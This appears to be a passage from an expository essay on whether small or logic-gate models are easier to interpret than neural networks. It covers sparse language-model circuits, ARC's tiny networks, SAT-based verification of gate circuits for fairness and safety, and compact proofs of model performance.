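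The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has made the best-known case for small models. Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use models they can read instead of opaque models with explanations added afterwards, because such explanations are often unreliable. Rudin and colleagues also argue that choosing a readable model need not reduce accuracy. For many datasets, they say, a very large number of different models are about equally accurate, because limited and noisy data can't single out one as best. If that set of models is large and varied enough, it probably includes a small one, though that model still has to be found.

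Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will commit further crimes. A list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicts re-arrest about as well. Yue and Jha got a similar result on re-arrest data, where their eight methods all scored between 62.5% and 68.1%, and the decision trees reached 63.7% with only one or two questions.

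A simple model can even come first. Naive Bayes, a method that weighs the evidence from each input separately and adds it up, is close to a scoring model. It scored 83.2% for heart disease, the best of the eight methods, with 78 parameters against the logic network's 209. (The test set had only 74 patients, so the lead of less than two points over the logic network could easily be luck.)

But Rudin's argument gives reason to expect a small, accurate model only when many good models exist, which has to be checked for each task. On the letters and the phone-sensor data, none of the small trees came close in accuracy. Tasks like these have many classes or raw measurements that mean little individually, and image tasks have both.

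Two equally accurate small models can reach the same decision by different rules. Someone who understands one of them can check it for unfairness or mistakes, but can't assume that its rule describes how the disease or crime it predicts actually works.

### Questions that a computer can answer quickly

Computer scientists can also compare types of model without human readers, by working out how hard it is for a computer to answer certain questions about a model's decisions. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) did this for decision trees whose branches may rejoin, weighted sums with a cutoff, and neural networks.

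In the table, "fast" means the same as in the discussion of satisfiability, and "hard" means that a fast method for the problem would also give a fast method for satisfiability.

| Question | Tree-like diagram | Weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few inputs would have to change to reverse the decision? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Are these input values a sufficient reason for the decision? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
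| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Hard | Fast | Hard |
| With some inputs fixed, how many of the possible cases get a yes? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

The third row is consistent with the quick method for removing useless conditions, because that method may not find the shortest reason. It stops when no remaining condition can be removed, but starting with a different condition might have led to a shorter reason. Finding the shortest reason is hard even for ordinary decision trees. It is easy for a weighted sum, because the computer only has to take the inputs that contributed most to the decision.

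Weighted sums do worse on the last question, but only if the weights can be long numbers. If the weights are small whole numbers, as on a typical medical score sheet, a computer can tally how many combinations give each total, adding one input at a time. For the clinic's three risk factors, the final tally is one combination with no points, three with one point, three with two and one with three, so four of the eight combinations lead to a referral. With 20 risk factors worth up to five points each, the tally has at most 101 entries, while a full list of combinations would have more than a million.

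Logic-gate circuits belong with the neural networks in the table, although the table doesn't list them. Barceló and colleagues show how to turn any circuit quickly into an equivalent neural network, so a fast method for neural networks would work for circuits too. The questions are also hard for circuits. For example, if a circuit outputs 0 for one input, checking whether any change to that input would reverse the decision means checking whether the circuit can ever output 1, which is the satisfiability problem. By this standard, replacing a neural network with a tree helps a lot, but replacing it with gates doesn't help.

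Some of the tree's advantage comes from its size, however, because "fast" means fast relative to the size of the model. The tree for "at least 10 of 20" has over 350,000 questions, while the circuit has 84 gates, so a fast method for the tree has much more to search.

These results also describe how hard the questions are for a computer in the worst case. A computer can quickly answer three of the four questions about a tree that no person could read in a lifetime. Barceló and colleagues say they are not offering the definitive account of interpretability, which most researchers define in terms of people. Their ranking is a better guide to which models a machine could check for a reader than to which models a person could read.

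### XCON and its 6,200 rules

All the large models so far came from training or from arithmetic. The program XCON is a test of whether people do better with rules they have written themselves. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer, used it in the 1980s to work out how to configure the computer systems it sold. People wrote XCON's rules by hand, using the names of real components, so it had all the labels that Wentworth considers essential to interpretability.

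*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change.

Changing a rule safely is a demanding test of whether someone can read a system, because they have to foresee which other rules the change will affect. A person could presumably understand any one of XCON's rules, like a single gate, in a minute or so. Some of the trouble came from new products, which would have required repeated revisions even to a small set of rules. But DEC's products had also become too complicated for one person to keep track of. Its engineers divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialize in part of the product range, and they began writing XCON's successor in RIME, a new rule language the company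 had developed.

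## Logic-gate networks compared with large language models

Large language models are far bigger than XCON. They are neural networks that continue a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and they have billions of weights. Anyone can write a language model as gates, so gates are not necessarily more readable than weights.

### A language model written as gates

Language models already run on chips made of gates, so converting one into a logic-gate network needs no new mathematics, and the only question is how many gates it takes. Yue and Jha counted the gates that ordinary neural networks would need on their 20 datasets, with every number stored in 16 bits. By their count, adding two 16-bit whole numbers takes 140 gates (5 for the last digit and 9 for each of the other 15), and multiplying them takes more.

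Their largest neural network recognizes activities from phone sensors and has about 20,400 parameters, nearly all of them weights. A prediction takes about 40,500 operations, or two per weight, because the network multiplies each weight by a signal and adds the result to a running total. Those operations take 25.1 million gates, or about 620 gates per operation.

The same ratios give an estimate for a language model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards:

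$$7 \text{ billion weights} \times 2 \text{ operations} \times 620 \text{ gates} \approx 8.7 \text{ trillion gates}$$

This circuit produces one token. It has about 140,000 times as many gates as the largest logic-gate network for photographs. At five seconds per gate, a person would need 1.4 million years to trace it once.

The estimate is rough. Yue and Jha count an XOR as three gates, and counting it as one might reduce the total to 5 trillion. The estimate also leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. But synthesis software could simplify many of the multiplications, because the weights are known in advance. The total would almost certainly still be in the billions or trillions.

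This circuit gives exactly the same outputs as the original language model, and every gate in it has a known truth table. The circuit is still as hard to understand as the model, so explicit gates alone don't make a model readable.

The gate count exaggerates how complicated the circuit is. Nearly all of the circuit consists of copies of two modules, one that multiplies and one that adds, and a reader has to learn each only once. The copies differ in their weights. Listing 7 billion weights takes 112 billion bits, whereas an arbitrary circuit of 8.7 trillion gates would take about 780 trillion bits by the formula for description length. Someone trying to understand the model would do better to study the weights than the gates.

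Weights can be easier to read than gates. For example, a single unit of a neural network can compute the clinic's referral rule as a points score, which is clearer than the four-gate circuit.

### What bits and two-input units change

A logic-gate network still differs from a language model in its usual form. Its signals are bits instead of decimals, each unit has two inputs instead of thousands, and it never rounds a result. These properties aren't enough to make a model readable, since the trillions of gates in the converted language model have them too, but they might help with a smaller model.

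Using bits removes one kind of ambiguity. Suppose a unit in a neural network outputs 0.1 when both its inputs are 0, 0.4 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The unit can be read as an AND if outputs above 0.6 count as 1, or as an OR if the cutoff is 0.2. Later units might rely on either distinction, or on both.

In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, such choices multiplied quickly. Their XOR network had only six hidden units, but 85 different parts of it could each compute XOR perfectly without the rest. Each part had an average of 536 consistent readings as logic gates, for a total of 45,543. When they varied the width of the two hidden layers from two units to five, no network had exactly one reading, and the median number rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they examined only the sparser parts.

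The number of rival explanations fell when researchers trained one network to compute several gates at once, at least up to four gates, perhaps because a network with more to do in the same space leaves less room for them. But when they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that could each do the job of those layers.

Readers don't have to choose a cutoff when they analyze a logic-gate network, but the network may still contain several groups of gates that could each do the same job, especially when its output combines the votes of thousands of final gates.

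Limiting each unit to two inputs mostly helps with tracing, because a reader who wants to know why a wire is 1 has only two other wires to check. But a rule that depends on 50 inputs takes at least 49 two-input gates, and most of them produce intermediate signals that the reader also has to name. A single weighted sum of the 50 inputs might be easier to describe.

Rounding matters least to someone trying to read a network. In the usual 16-bit floating-point format, numbers just above 2,048 are two apart, so adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 again, however many times it is repeated. Adding two 1s together first and then adding the result to 2,048 gives 2,050. The order of additions can therefore change a neural network's output slightly, which makes it harder to prove things about the network but rarely hides what it is doing.

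### A network with 432 weights

Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability have spent years trying to read neural networks despite these disadvantages. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks to serve as test cases. Each network has between 8 and 1,408 parameters and was trained on a simple task.

ARC spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the list one number at a time and keep a few internal values, which they update after each number. The smallest handles lists of two numbers and keeps two internal values, *p* and *q*, which start at 0. From studying its ten weights, the researchers were able to write a version by hand that never makes a mistake. When a number *x* arrives, it computes

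$$p' = \max(0,\; x - p + q), \qquad q' = \max(0,\; p - q - x)$$

For the list 3, 5, the first number gives *p* = 3 and *q* = 0, and the second gives *p* = 2 and *q* = 0. The score for the first position is *p* − *q*, or 2, and the score for the second is *q* − *p*, or −2. The network picks the first position, which is correct because 3 is the second-largest number. In general, *p* − *q* ends up as the second number minus the first, so its sign shows which number is smaller.

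The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but some quantities that should be equal differ slightly. As a result, it gets about one list in 13,000 wrong, in cases where the two numbers are very close.

ARC defines full understanding unusually strictly. An explanation must yield an estimate of the model's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. The researchers then add up the surprise in the facts the explanation uses and any surprise that remains about the accuracy. A fact with an even chance of being true counts as one bit, and one with a 1-in-1,024 chance counts as ten. The explanation is complete if the total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training applied to produce this model instead of a random one.

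For the network with ten weights, the researchers checked the sign of each weight and whether four of them were larger than 1, for 14 bits. Comparing the sizes of some combined weights added 4 more. They also found two pairs of combined weights that matched to within one part in 2,048, which added 11 bits per pair and brought the total to about 40. Training probably needed about that much selection to make the pairs match so closely, so the researchers are fairly comfortable saying they fully understand this network.

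| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy of trained network | How much ARC could explain | Accuracy of handmade version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | All of it | 100% |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less all of it | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 5 of its 16 internal values | 99% |

The method used for ten weights effectively checks every case. That doesn't work for larger networks, because the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the surprise from checking them all would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights. By the same standard, filling in a truth table with billions of rows would not count as understanding a deep logic-gate circuit, even though the table would predict every output.

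The researchers looked for internal values with a recognizable meaning in the 432-weight network. One stores the largest number seen before the latest one, and another stores how far the latest number exceeds that earlier maximum. Two more use the largest number so far with one recent number left out. This is useful because leaving a number out lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. But most of the other 11 internal values have too many strong connections to interpret this way.

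At 16 bits per weight, this network takes about 6,900 bits to write down. The 320-gate adder takes about 7,000, and a student can understand it in an afternoon. Descriptions of almost the same length can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to read.

Passing ARC's test requires more than readability as defined here. Someone who knows the task can predict the 432-weight network's answer 95.3% of the time without looking at the weights, but nobody can yet derive that figure from the weights or explain in general which lists the network gets wrong. The 72-gate networks for the MONK-2 problem raised the same difficulty, since the obvious rule described them well except for their mistakes.

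The handmade version for lists of ten also uses 22 internal values, compared with 16 in the trained one, and is more accurate and easier to explain. Training may have made the smaller network harder to read by fitting the task into too few internal values, much as circuits lost their modules when engineers used fewer gates.

Some readers have since made progress in the comments under *AlgZoo*. One described four of the internal values with a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in those values. Another reader found that the internal values follow a spiral as the network processes the list, so that the angle records a position. That reader also suggested how the network distinguishes lists where the largest number comes first from lists where it comes second.

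Someone replied to ask whether this could be turned into an estimate of the network's accuracy, which would require deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. The reader responded with a more detailed analysis but no such estimate. By late September 2026, ARC's blog listed no post announcing a full explanation, though one may have appeared elsewhere.

ARC has also set the easier challenge of estimating the 432-weight network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as one could by testing it on random lists with the same amount of computation. Its researchers would regard even this as a major breakthrough for most of the larger models in the collection.

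*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a success of this kind for wide networks with random weights. The method calculates how each layer transforms the whole range of possible inputs, and it needs less arithmetic than sampling does for the same precision. But these networks are untrained, so they have no learned structure for the method to find. The method also produces a number, which may be useful to a computer without helping a person understand the network.

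### Reading small parts of language models

People who study language models usually try to explain one behaviour at a time. In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI did this with models in which they had forced most weights to be zero, in some cases all but about one in a thousand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes how they trained the models on Python code and used 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, an automated search removed as much of the model as it could while keeping performance above a set level.

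One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes two signals from the opening mark. One indicates that there is a quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later component, called an attention head, uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where that signal determines which mark the model writes.

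Another circuit keeps track of whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text. It first copies the variable's name to the place where the program assigns its value. When the name appears again, the model uses it to find that place and look up the value. The researchers are less sure of this explanation, which describes only part of what the circuit does.

These circuits are as small as the logic-gate circuits that people can read, but they are fragments of much larger models. The components that close quotations have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses only 9 of them. The circuit that counts brackets has a few connections in its simplified form, but its six channels have 283 connections to other parts of the model. Some signals also mean something different in other kinds of text, so a name that correctly describes a signal in one task may be wrong elsewhere.

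Forcing weights to zero produced circuits about a sixteenth the size of those with the same task performance in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Making the models wider without adding nonzero weights improved their predictions and made their circuits smaller, which is another case where more room made a model easier to read. However, sparse models took 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

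Anthropic took a different approach in 2025 with circuit tracing, which works on ordinary language models that people use. Researchers train a substitute for parts of the model, built from units that are usually inactive and often have a recognizable meaning, such as "Texas". For a given prompt, they draw a graph of how these units influenced one another and the answer. Anthropic estimated that people needed a few hours to understand such a graph, even for prompts of tens of words, and that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation.

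*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* mentions two more weaknesses of circuit tracing. It does not fully explain what determines which tokens attention heads attend to, and the connections between units are too noisy to give a clean circuit for all prompts, so researchers have to draw a new graph for each prompt. This resembles following one patient through the clinic's gates, though the graph uses named signals and leaves out most of the steps.

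A more complete result came in May 2026 for a model trained on the zeta map, a known mathematical rule that turns each path of a certain kind into another. These paths have equal numbers of upward and downward steps and never go below their starting height. *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that the researchers shrank the model until it had only one attention head in each of its two halves. They studied its attention patterns, disabled parts of it, and tested what information its signals contained. This led them to an explicit procedure for computing the map, based on the path's peaks.

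The procedure is useful because a person can apply it without the model. It describes the model itself less well, since the model seems to follow it only approximately. The researchers also found that even small models can arrive at different internal solutions when training starts from different random numbers.

### Logic-gate networks for language

Logic-gate networks have done much less with language than with pictures. *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, from August 2025, describes the first one to translate between languages. Its designers trained it on 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences, each sentence at most 16 words long. A table converts each word in a vocabulary of 16,000 into 1,024 signals. One group of gates reads the English sentence word by word, keeping a summary as it goes, and another produces the German translation from that summary.

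The network has 1.526 million gates, about 84% of them in the last stage, where each of the 16,000 words has 30 final gates that determine its score. The network reuses the same gates for every word, so translating a full 16-word sentence takes about 24 million gate evaluations. A person who spent five seconds on each evaluation would need nearly four years of nonstop work.

The researchers measured translation quality with the BLEU score, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how many short word sequences match a human translation.

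| Model | BLEU score | Words predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, the design behind most language models | 5.98 | 35.3% |
| GRU, an older design with a memory | 5.41 | 34.2% |
| Logic-gate network during training, with blended gates | 5.00 | 30.9% |
| Simple recurrent neural network | 4.59 | 29.6% |
| Logic-gate network with one gate per unit | 4.39 | 27.7% |

All of these models translate poorly, since systems from 2014 already scored about 31 on other tests. The final logic-gate network, the only version made of actual gates, scored lowest. It lost more accuracy than the digit networks of 2022 did when each unit was fixed to one gate, partly because its word table also had to be converted from decimals to bits.

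In a separate test, the models had to repeat words they had seen earlier. At a distance of 12 words, the blended version got 64.6% right, compared with 28.1% for the GRU and 2.1% for the simple recurrent network. Logic gates may be well suited to storing a signal unchanged, because a pass-through gate copies a bit exactly.

The experiments measured translation and memory, and included no attempt to read the gates. Li and colleagues' tweet-sorting circuit is easier to interpret but does a much narrower job. Neither result gives much idea of what a logic-gate network with the abilities of a modern language model would look like, or whether anyone could train one.

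### Does the difficulty come from the weights or from what the model knows?

If a logic-gate network did learn as much as a language model, there is a good argument that it would be just as hard to read. 1a3orn made a version of this argument in the 2023 LessWrong post *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, which suggested that the large tables of weights in neural networks might be close to the most readable form that general AI can take. People often blame these tables for making AI hard to understand, and hope that some other design would be clearer.

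Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, has argued that any system that learns about the whole world from scratch will end up with an enormous number of unlabelled concepts and connections. Somebody still has to work out what each one means, whether the designer stores them as weights, gates or the nodes of a diagram.

The amount of information in a large language model supports this view. At 10 bits per second, reading the 112 billion bits of a 7-billion-weight model once would take about 355 years. Reading a design that stored the same knowledge in a tenth of the space would still take about 35 years. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) makes the more theoretical argument that most sufficiently large programs have no description much shorter than themselves, and that we shouldn't expect one for a neural network with typical weights. Like Shannon's theorem about circuits,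 this argument concerns typical cases, and a trained network is not typical.

But a large amount of knowledge can still be easy to consult. People can look up an entry in a large encyclopedia and understand it without reading the rest, because the entries have titles and mostly make sense separately. The tweet-sorting circuit is a little like this, since most of its description is a table of words that can be looked up one at a time. A design that kept a model's knowledge in separate, named pieces would help readers even if the amount of knowledge stayed the same.

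Some of the difficulty must come from how training arranges the computation, rather than from the knowledge a network stores. The 432-weight network stores no facts about the world and does a job that takes one sentence to describe, but researchers still can't fully explain it. The trained circuit for the Game of Life is further evidence, since it uses 336 active gates for a rule that a person can implement with 26.

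OpenAI's sparse models are the most direct evidence that design matters, because their circuits were smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. But the comparison covers only simple tasks. The researchers expect circuits for complicated behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large even if the method works well, and they acknowledge that such behaviour may have no simple description.

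ARC argues that its small networks are a necessary first step because a language model can easily find the second-largest number in a list, and fully understanding the model would include understanding how it does that. This seems right, but the language model's method might be easier to read than the 432-weight network's. The language model is far larger, and ARC's handmade version of the small network became easier to explain when it was made larger.

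Both sides are probably partly right. The amount of information a model stores sets a minimum length for any complete description of it, and for a language model that minimum is likely to be far more than one person could read. The model's design affects how much of that description a person must read to answer a particular question. Using two-input gates does little by itself to reduce that amount, because the usual training method does not label the signals or keep different tasks in separate parts of the network.

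The OpenAI researchers propose using sparse models in this more limited way. They would train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with links that translate signals between the two, and cover only one important subject, such as deception. In an early test, an ordinary model was about to close a double quotation. When the researchers changed the corresponding signal in its sparse partner, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The method worked less well in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

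## Checking by machine a circuit that no one can read

A person who can't read a circuit can still use a computer to check whether it ever does some particular thing. A logic-gate network translates exactly into a logical formula, with no decimals to round, so a SAT solver can search for an input that breaks a stated requirement. If no such input exists, the requirement holds for every input, including those nobody has tried.

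### From three gates to a formula

*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) uses a three-gate circuit as an example. Suppose a clinic used the circuit for referrals, where *a* is 1 if the patient is over 50, *b* is 1 if the patient smokes, and *c* is 1 if the patient's latest check-up was normal.

1. x = a AND b
2. y = NOT c
3. refer = x OR y

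The clinic refers older smokers, along with anyone whose latest check-up was not normal.

SAT solvers usually work on a list of clauses. A clause is an OR of wires, some of them flipped by a NOT, and the solver searches for wire values that make every clause true. Each gate becomes a few clauses that rule out wrong outputs.

| Gate | Clauses |
|---|---|
| x = a AND b | (NOT x OR a), (NOT x OR b), (x OR NOT a OR NOT b) |
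| y = NOT c | (y OR c), (NOT y OR NOT c) |
| refer = x OR y | (refer OR NOT x), (refer OR NOT y), (NOT refer OR x OR y) |

The first clause, for example, rules out *x* being 1 while *a* is 0. All eight clauses are true only when every wire has the value the circuit would give it.

To check a requirement, the user adds clauses that describe a violation. Suppose the clinic must refer every older smoker. In a violation, *a* and *b* would be 1 and "refer" would be 0. But when *a* and *b* are 1, the third clause forces x to be 1, and the first clause of the last gate then forces "refer" to be 1. This contradicts "refer" being 0, so no violation exists. The argument doesn't use the value of *c*, so it covers patients with and without a normal check-up.

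Now suppose the clinic must refer every smoker. In a violation, *b* would be 1 and "refer" would be 0, so x and y would both have to be 0. Then *c* must be 1 because y is 0, and *a* must be 0 because x is 0 while *b* is 1. This time the values don't contradict each other, so the solver returns them as a counterexample, a younger smoker with a normal check-up. Anyone can confirm it by tracing the three gates.

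Here each value forces the next. In a larger circuit, the solver often has to guess, which can take a very long time in the worst case. Writing the formula is easy at any size, because a two-input gate needs at most four clauses. A network of 48,000 gates needs at most 192,000 clauses, not counting those for the votes.

### Fairness checks on networks of up to 900 gates

Some requirements compare two patients. To find out whether age alone can change the clinic's decision, the user writes the eight clauses once for each patient and adds the requirement that *b* and *c* match while *a* and the decisions differ. The solver would return two smokers with normal check-ups, one over 50 and one not.

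Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, applied this method to trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates each, or 150 to 900 in total. They used records on loans, income, law students and re-arrest, and a version of the income task with five income brackets instead of two.

Their fairness requirement exempts borderline cases. They define the network's confidence as the winning class's share of all the votes, so 60 votes against 40 means 60% confidence. If the network is more confident than some threshold about one person, it must give the same answer for anyone who differs only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender or ethnicity. The researchers searched for the lowest threshold at which this held. To check robustness, they instead let each number in a person's record, such as age, change by a few steps.

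The formula also has to compare vote totals, so it includes a circuit that sorts each class's votes to put the ones first. For example, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 becomes 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and the 1 in third place means there were at least three ones.

For two example networks, one with 900 gates, every fairness query took less than 10 seconds. The search for a threshold finished within the eight-hour limit for nearly all the networks. The exceptions were the loan-data networks with more than 100 gates per layer. Only one of these finished, and only for gender. The solver therefore mostly failed to finish on loan-data networks of 450 gates, although it finished on networks of 900 gates for other tasks. Kresse and colleagues suggest that the number of input bits matters, and the loan data had the most features.

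On the income data, adding gates to the last layer made the solver much slower, while adding them to earlier layers made little difference. This fits the expectation that counting votes is the hard part. Adding gates to the last layer also improved accuracy more than adding them to earlier layers (83.4% against 82.6%), which makes it harder to get a network that is both accurate and easy to check.

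Ordinary neural networks seem harder to check. Kresse and colleagues cite earlier work on some of the same tasks in which a straightforward method could verify only one neural network under a three-day limit, though they warn that direct comparisons are difficult. Their largest network is still smaller than the 1,280-gate income network of 2022, so the results provide little evidence about digit networks with tens of thousands of gates.

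Later work moved from classifying records to controlling simulated robots. In *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, Kresse and Lampert (2025) trained circuits of small lookup tables that controlled the robots about as well as ordinary neural networks. The wiring is sparse enough for a person to see which inputs can influence an action.

A controller's mistake can cause an accident many steps later. For example, a car may be going too fast to stop by the time an obstacle is close. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, therefore calculate, step by step, all the states the machine could reach and check whether any are unsafe. If some are, their program searches earlier steps for safer actions. It then patches the circuit to take those actions in the affected situations, without changing its behavior in any others. The method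 repaired unsafe controllers in three simulated tasks.

Nobody has to understand the controller to repair it this way. The patches could even make it harder to read, since each one adds exceptions to whatever rule the controller had learned.

### Believing a proof that nobody can read

When a solver reports that no violation exists, it may have gone through millions of steps that no person will follow. Philosophers have argued about such proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used more than a thousand hours of computer calculation to prove the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ.

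Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was a new kind of proof because no mathematician could go through all of it and see that each step follows. He argued that belief in the theorem rested partly on evidence that the computer worked properly, much as belief in a laboratory result rests on the instruments. He compared this to a community that accepts a result because a brilliant mathematician called Simon says it is true. In his view, accepting the theorem meant changing the idea of a proof.

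Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check a proof and has nothing to do with what makes it a proof, and that a computer gives them another way to check. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that ordinary mathematics already depends on empirical beliefs, such as the belief that someone has done a long calculation correctly.

These replies seem right about logic-gate networks. Someone who traced 48,000 gates by hand would almost certainly make mistakes, so a machine's result deserves more trust than theirs. Many SAT solvers can also record their reasoning for a much simpler program to check, which reduces how much people have to trust. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to settle a problem about whole numbers, with a proof of about 200 terabytes. Reading it at 10 bits per second would take 5 million years, but a checking program has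 confirmed it.

Even so, Teller's reply concerns whether people can know that a result is true, and they may still not know why it is true. A manager could be certain that the clinic refers every older smoker without knowing what it does with everyone else.

The manager also has to read the requirement, and it is easy to check the wrong one. On the income data, Kresse and colleagues let each number move by four or five steps and found robustness thresholds that no possible input could reach. The guarantee was true only because it applied to nobody, which they discovered through a separate test. A network that gives everyone the same answer would also pass every fairness and robustness check.

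A correct result can also cover less than it seems to. The fairness check compares people who match in everything except the sensitive attribute. If occupation were an input, the check would miss a network that treated ethnic groups differently because of their occupations. Similarly, the proof that a controller is safe assumes that the equations describing the machine's motion are accurate.

For some tasks, people can't write down the requirement they care about most. Nobody has an exact definition of which pictures show a seven, so a solver can't prove that a network recognizes sevens. It could prove that changing any one pixel in a particular picture never changes the network's answer, but that is much less informative.

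A reader can still learn a circuit's rule by checking requirements. Suppose a solver confirms that the clinic refers every older smoker, everyone without a normal check-up, and nobody else. Together, these facts are the rule. A reader can predict the circuit's outputs from any requirement that determines all of them in terms the reader knows.

### Reasons for a single decision

People affected by a decision usually want to know the reason for it, and that reason can be far shorter than the rule. In the clinic, being over 50 and smoking is a sufficient reason for referral, because these two values fix the output whatever the third input is. The solver's first result already proved this. To test whether any set of values is a sufficient reason, a user fixes those values and asks the solver whether the other inputs can change the output.

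The solver could also settle the doubt about Suh and Jha's hepatitis C explanation. It would hold the three enzyme conditions fixed and search for a fourth measurement that made the network output "healthy".

A useful reason should contain no unnecessary values. A program can remove them one at a time, as it would for a branch of a decision tree, but for a circuit it needs a SAT query to test each removal. A picture with 784 input bits therefore needs at most 784 queries, though some may be slow.

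Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, use such reasons to look for bias, meaning decisions that depend on protected features. Suppose the clinic should ignore age, and it refers an older smoker whose latest check-up was not normal. This referral has two sufficient reasons, the check-up result and the combination of age and smoking. The decision isn't biased, because the check-up result is enough at any age.

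But the first reason shows that the clinic treats someone else differently because of age. If age is necessary in that reason, smoking alone can't be sufficient, so there must be a smoker whom the clinic doesn't refer. The clinic refers every smoker over 50, so this person must be 50 or younger, and would be referred if they were over 50. We can therefore tell from one unbiased decision that the clinic's rule is biased, without reading the whole circuit.

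How long a reason has to be depends on the rule, and gate count is a poor guide to it.

| Rule | Gates | Values in a sufficient reason for "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 10 risk factors | 9 | 1 |
| At least 10 of 20 risk factors | 84 | 10 |
| An odd number of 20 risk factors | 19 | 20 |

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how long these reasons are in logic-gate networks. Reasons for picture recognition may well be long, because the fixed pixels must guarantee the answer however the remaining pixels are filled in, even with patterns that look like nothing. Suppose "seven" leads by 20 votes and each unfixed pixel could reduce that lead by one. The reason could then leave out fewer than 20 of the pixels that the network uses. Joao Marques-Silva and Alexey Ignatiev, who developed many of the methods for finding these reasons, have named excessive length as one of their main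 limitations.

One response is to accept reasons that nearly always work. Wäldchen and colleagues fix some of the inputs, set the others at random, and measure how often the output stays the same. For an older smoker with a normal check-up, fixing age and smoking preserves the referral every time. Fixing smoking alone gives a shorter reason, which preserves the referral in three of the four cases, or 75%. This calculation treats every combination of the other inputs as equally likely, which is far from true of patients or handwritten digits.

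Finding the shortest reason of this kind appears to be even harder than satisfiability. A computer may have to search through a huge number of possible sets of inputs and, for each set, count how many combinations of the remaining inputs preserve the output. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that the problem is among the hardest in NP^PP, a class that combines this kind of search and counting.

Sampling makes the counting manageable in practice, but the search remains hard. They also proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a reason much closer in length to the shortest one than a list of all the inputs would be. This worst-case result doesn't stop a program from finding a strict reason from which nothing can be dropped.

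*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) identifies a type of circuit for which explanations can be found quickly. These circuits have few majority votes, and their wiring is simple by a measure called rank-width. Large networks with random wiring are unlikely to qualify.

### Shorter proofs and what they require

Understanding a model can make it easier to prove things about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on 151 very small transformers. Each model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and returns the largest, and the models are right about 99.9% of the time. The researchers wanted to prove that a model's accuracy was at least some figure, using as little calculation as possible. (ARC, whose test of full understanding is based on a related idea, funded the project.)

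They first worked out how the models do the task. A model gives larger numbers more attention, multiplying it by about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copies the number with the most attention. They used this explanation to write 102 kinds of proof, which relied on it to different degrees.

| What the proof uses | Calculations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it runs the model on all 16.8 million lists | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
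| The model's division into three separate paths | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| The explanation of how the paths work | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about 4 million times less calculation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. It is shorter because the researchers showed that lists with at most three different numbers cover all the others. The third saves much less calculation and loses many more percentage points.

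Gross and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs seem both to require and to provide more understanding. They also found that when a simplified description matched a model more closely, proofs of the same length gave better guarantees. The evidence comes from one simple task, and they admit that the proofs led to no fundamentally new insights. Still, such proofs offer a way to grade explanations without relying on how convincing people find them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the approach as a way to assess accuracy and simplicity together.

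The same relation holds for the 8-bit adder. Knowing that it repeats one module reduced the check to eight rows, which is as reliable as checking every row because the copies are exact.

The parts of a trained model that nobody understands weaken what can be proved about it. Each simplification in a proof introduces a small error, and the proof has to assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way unless someone can explain why they don't. Gross and colleagues found that this worst case could be orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made some guarantees worthless.

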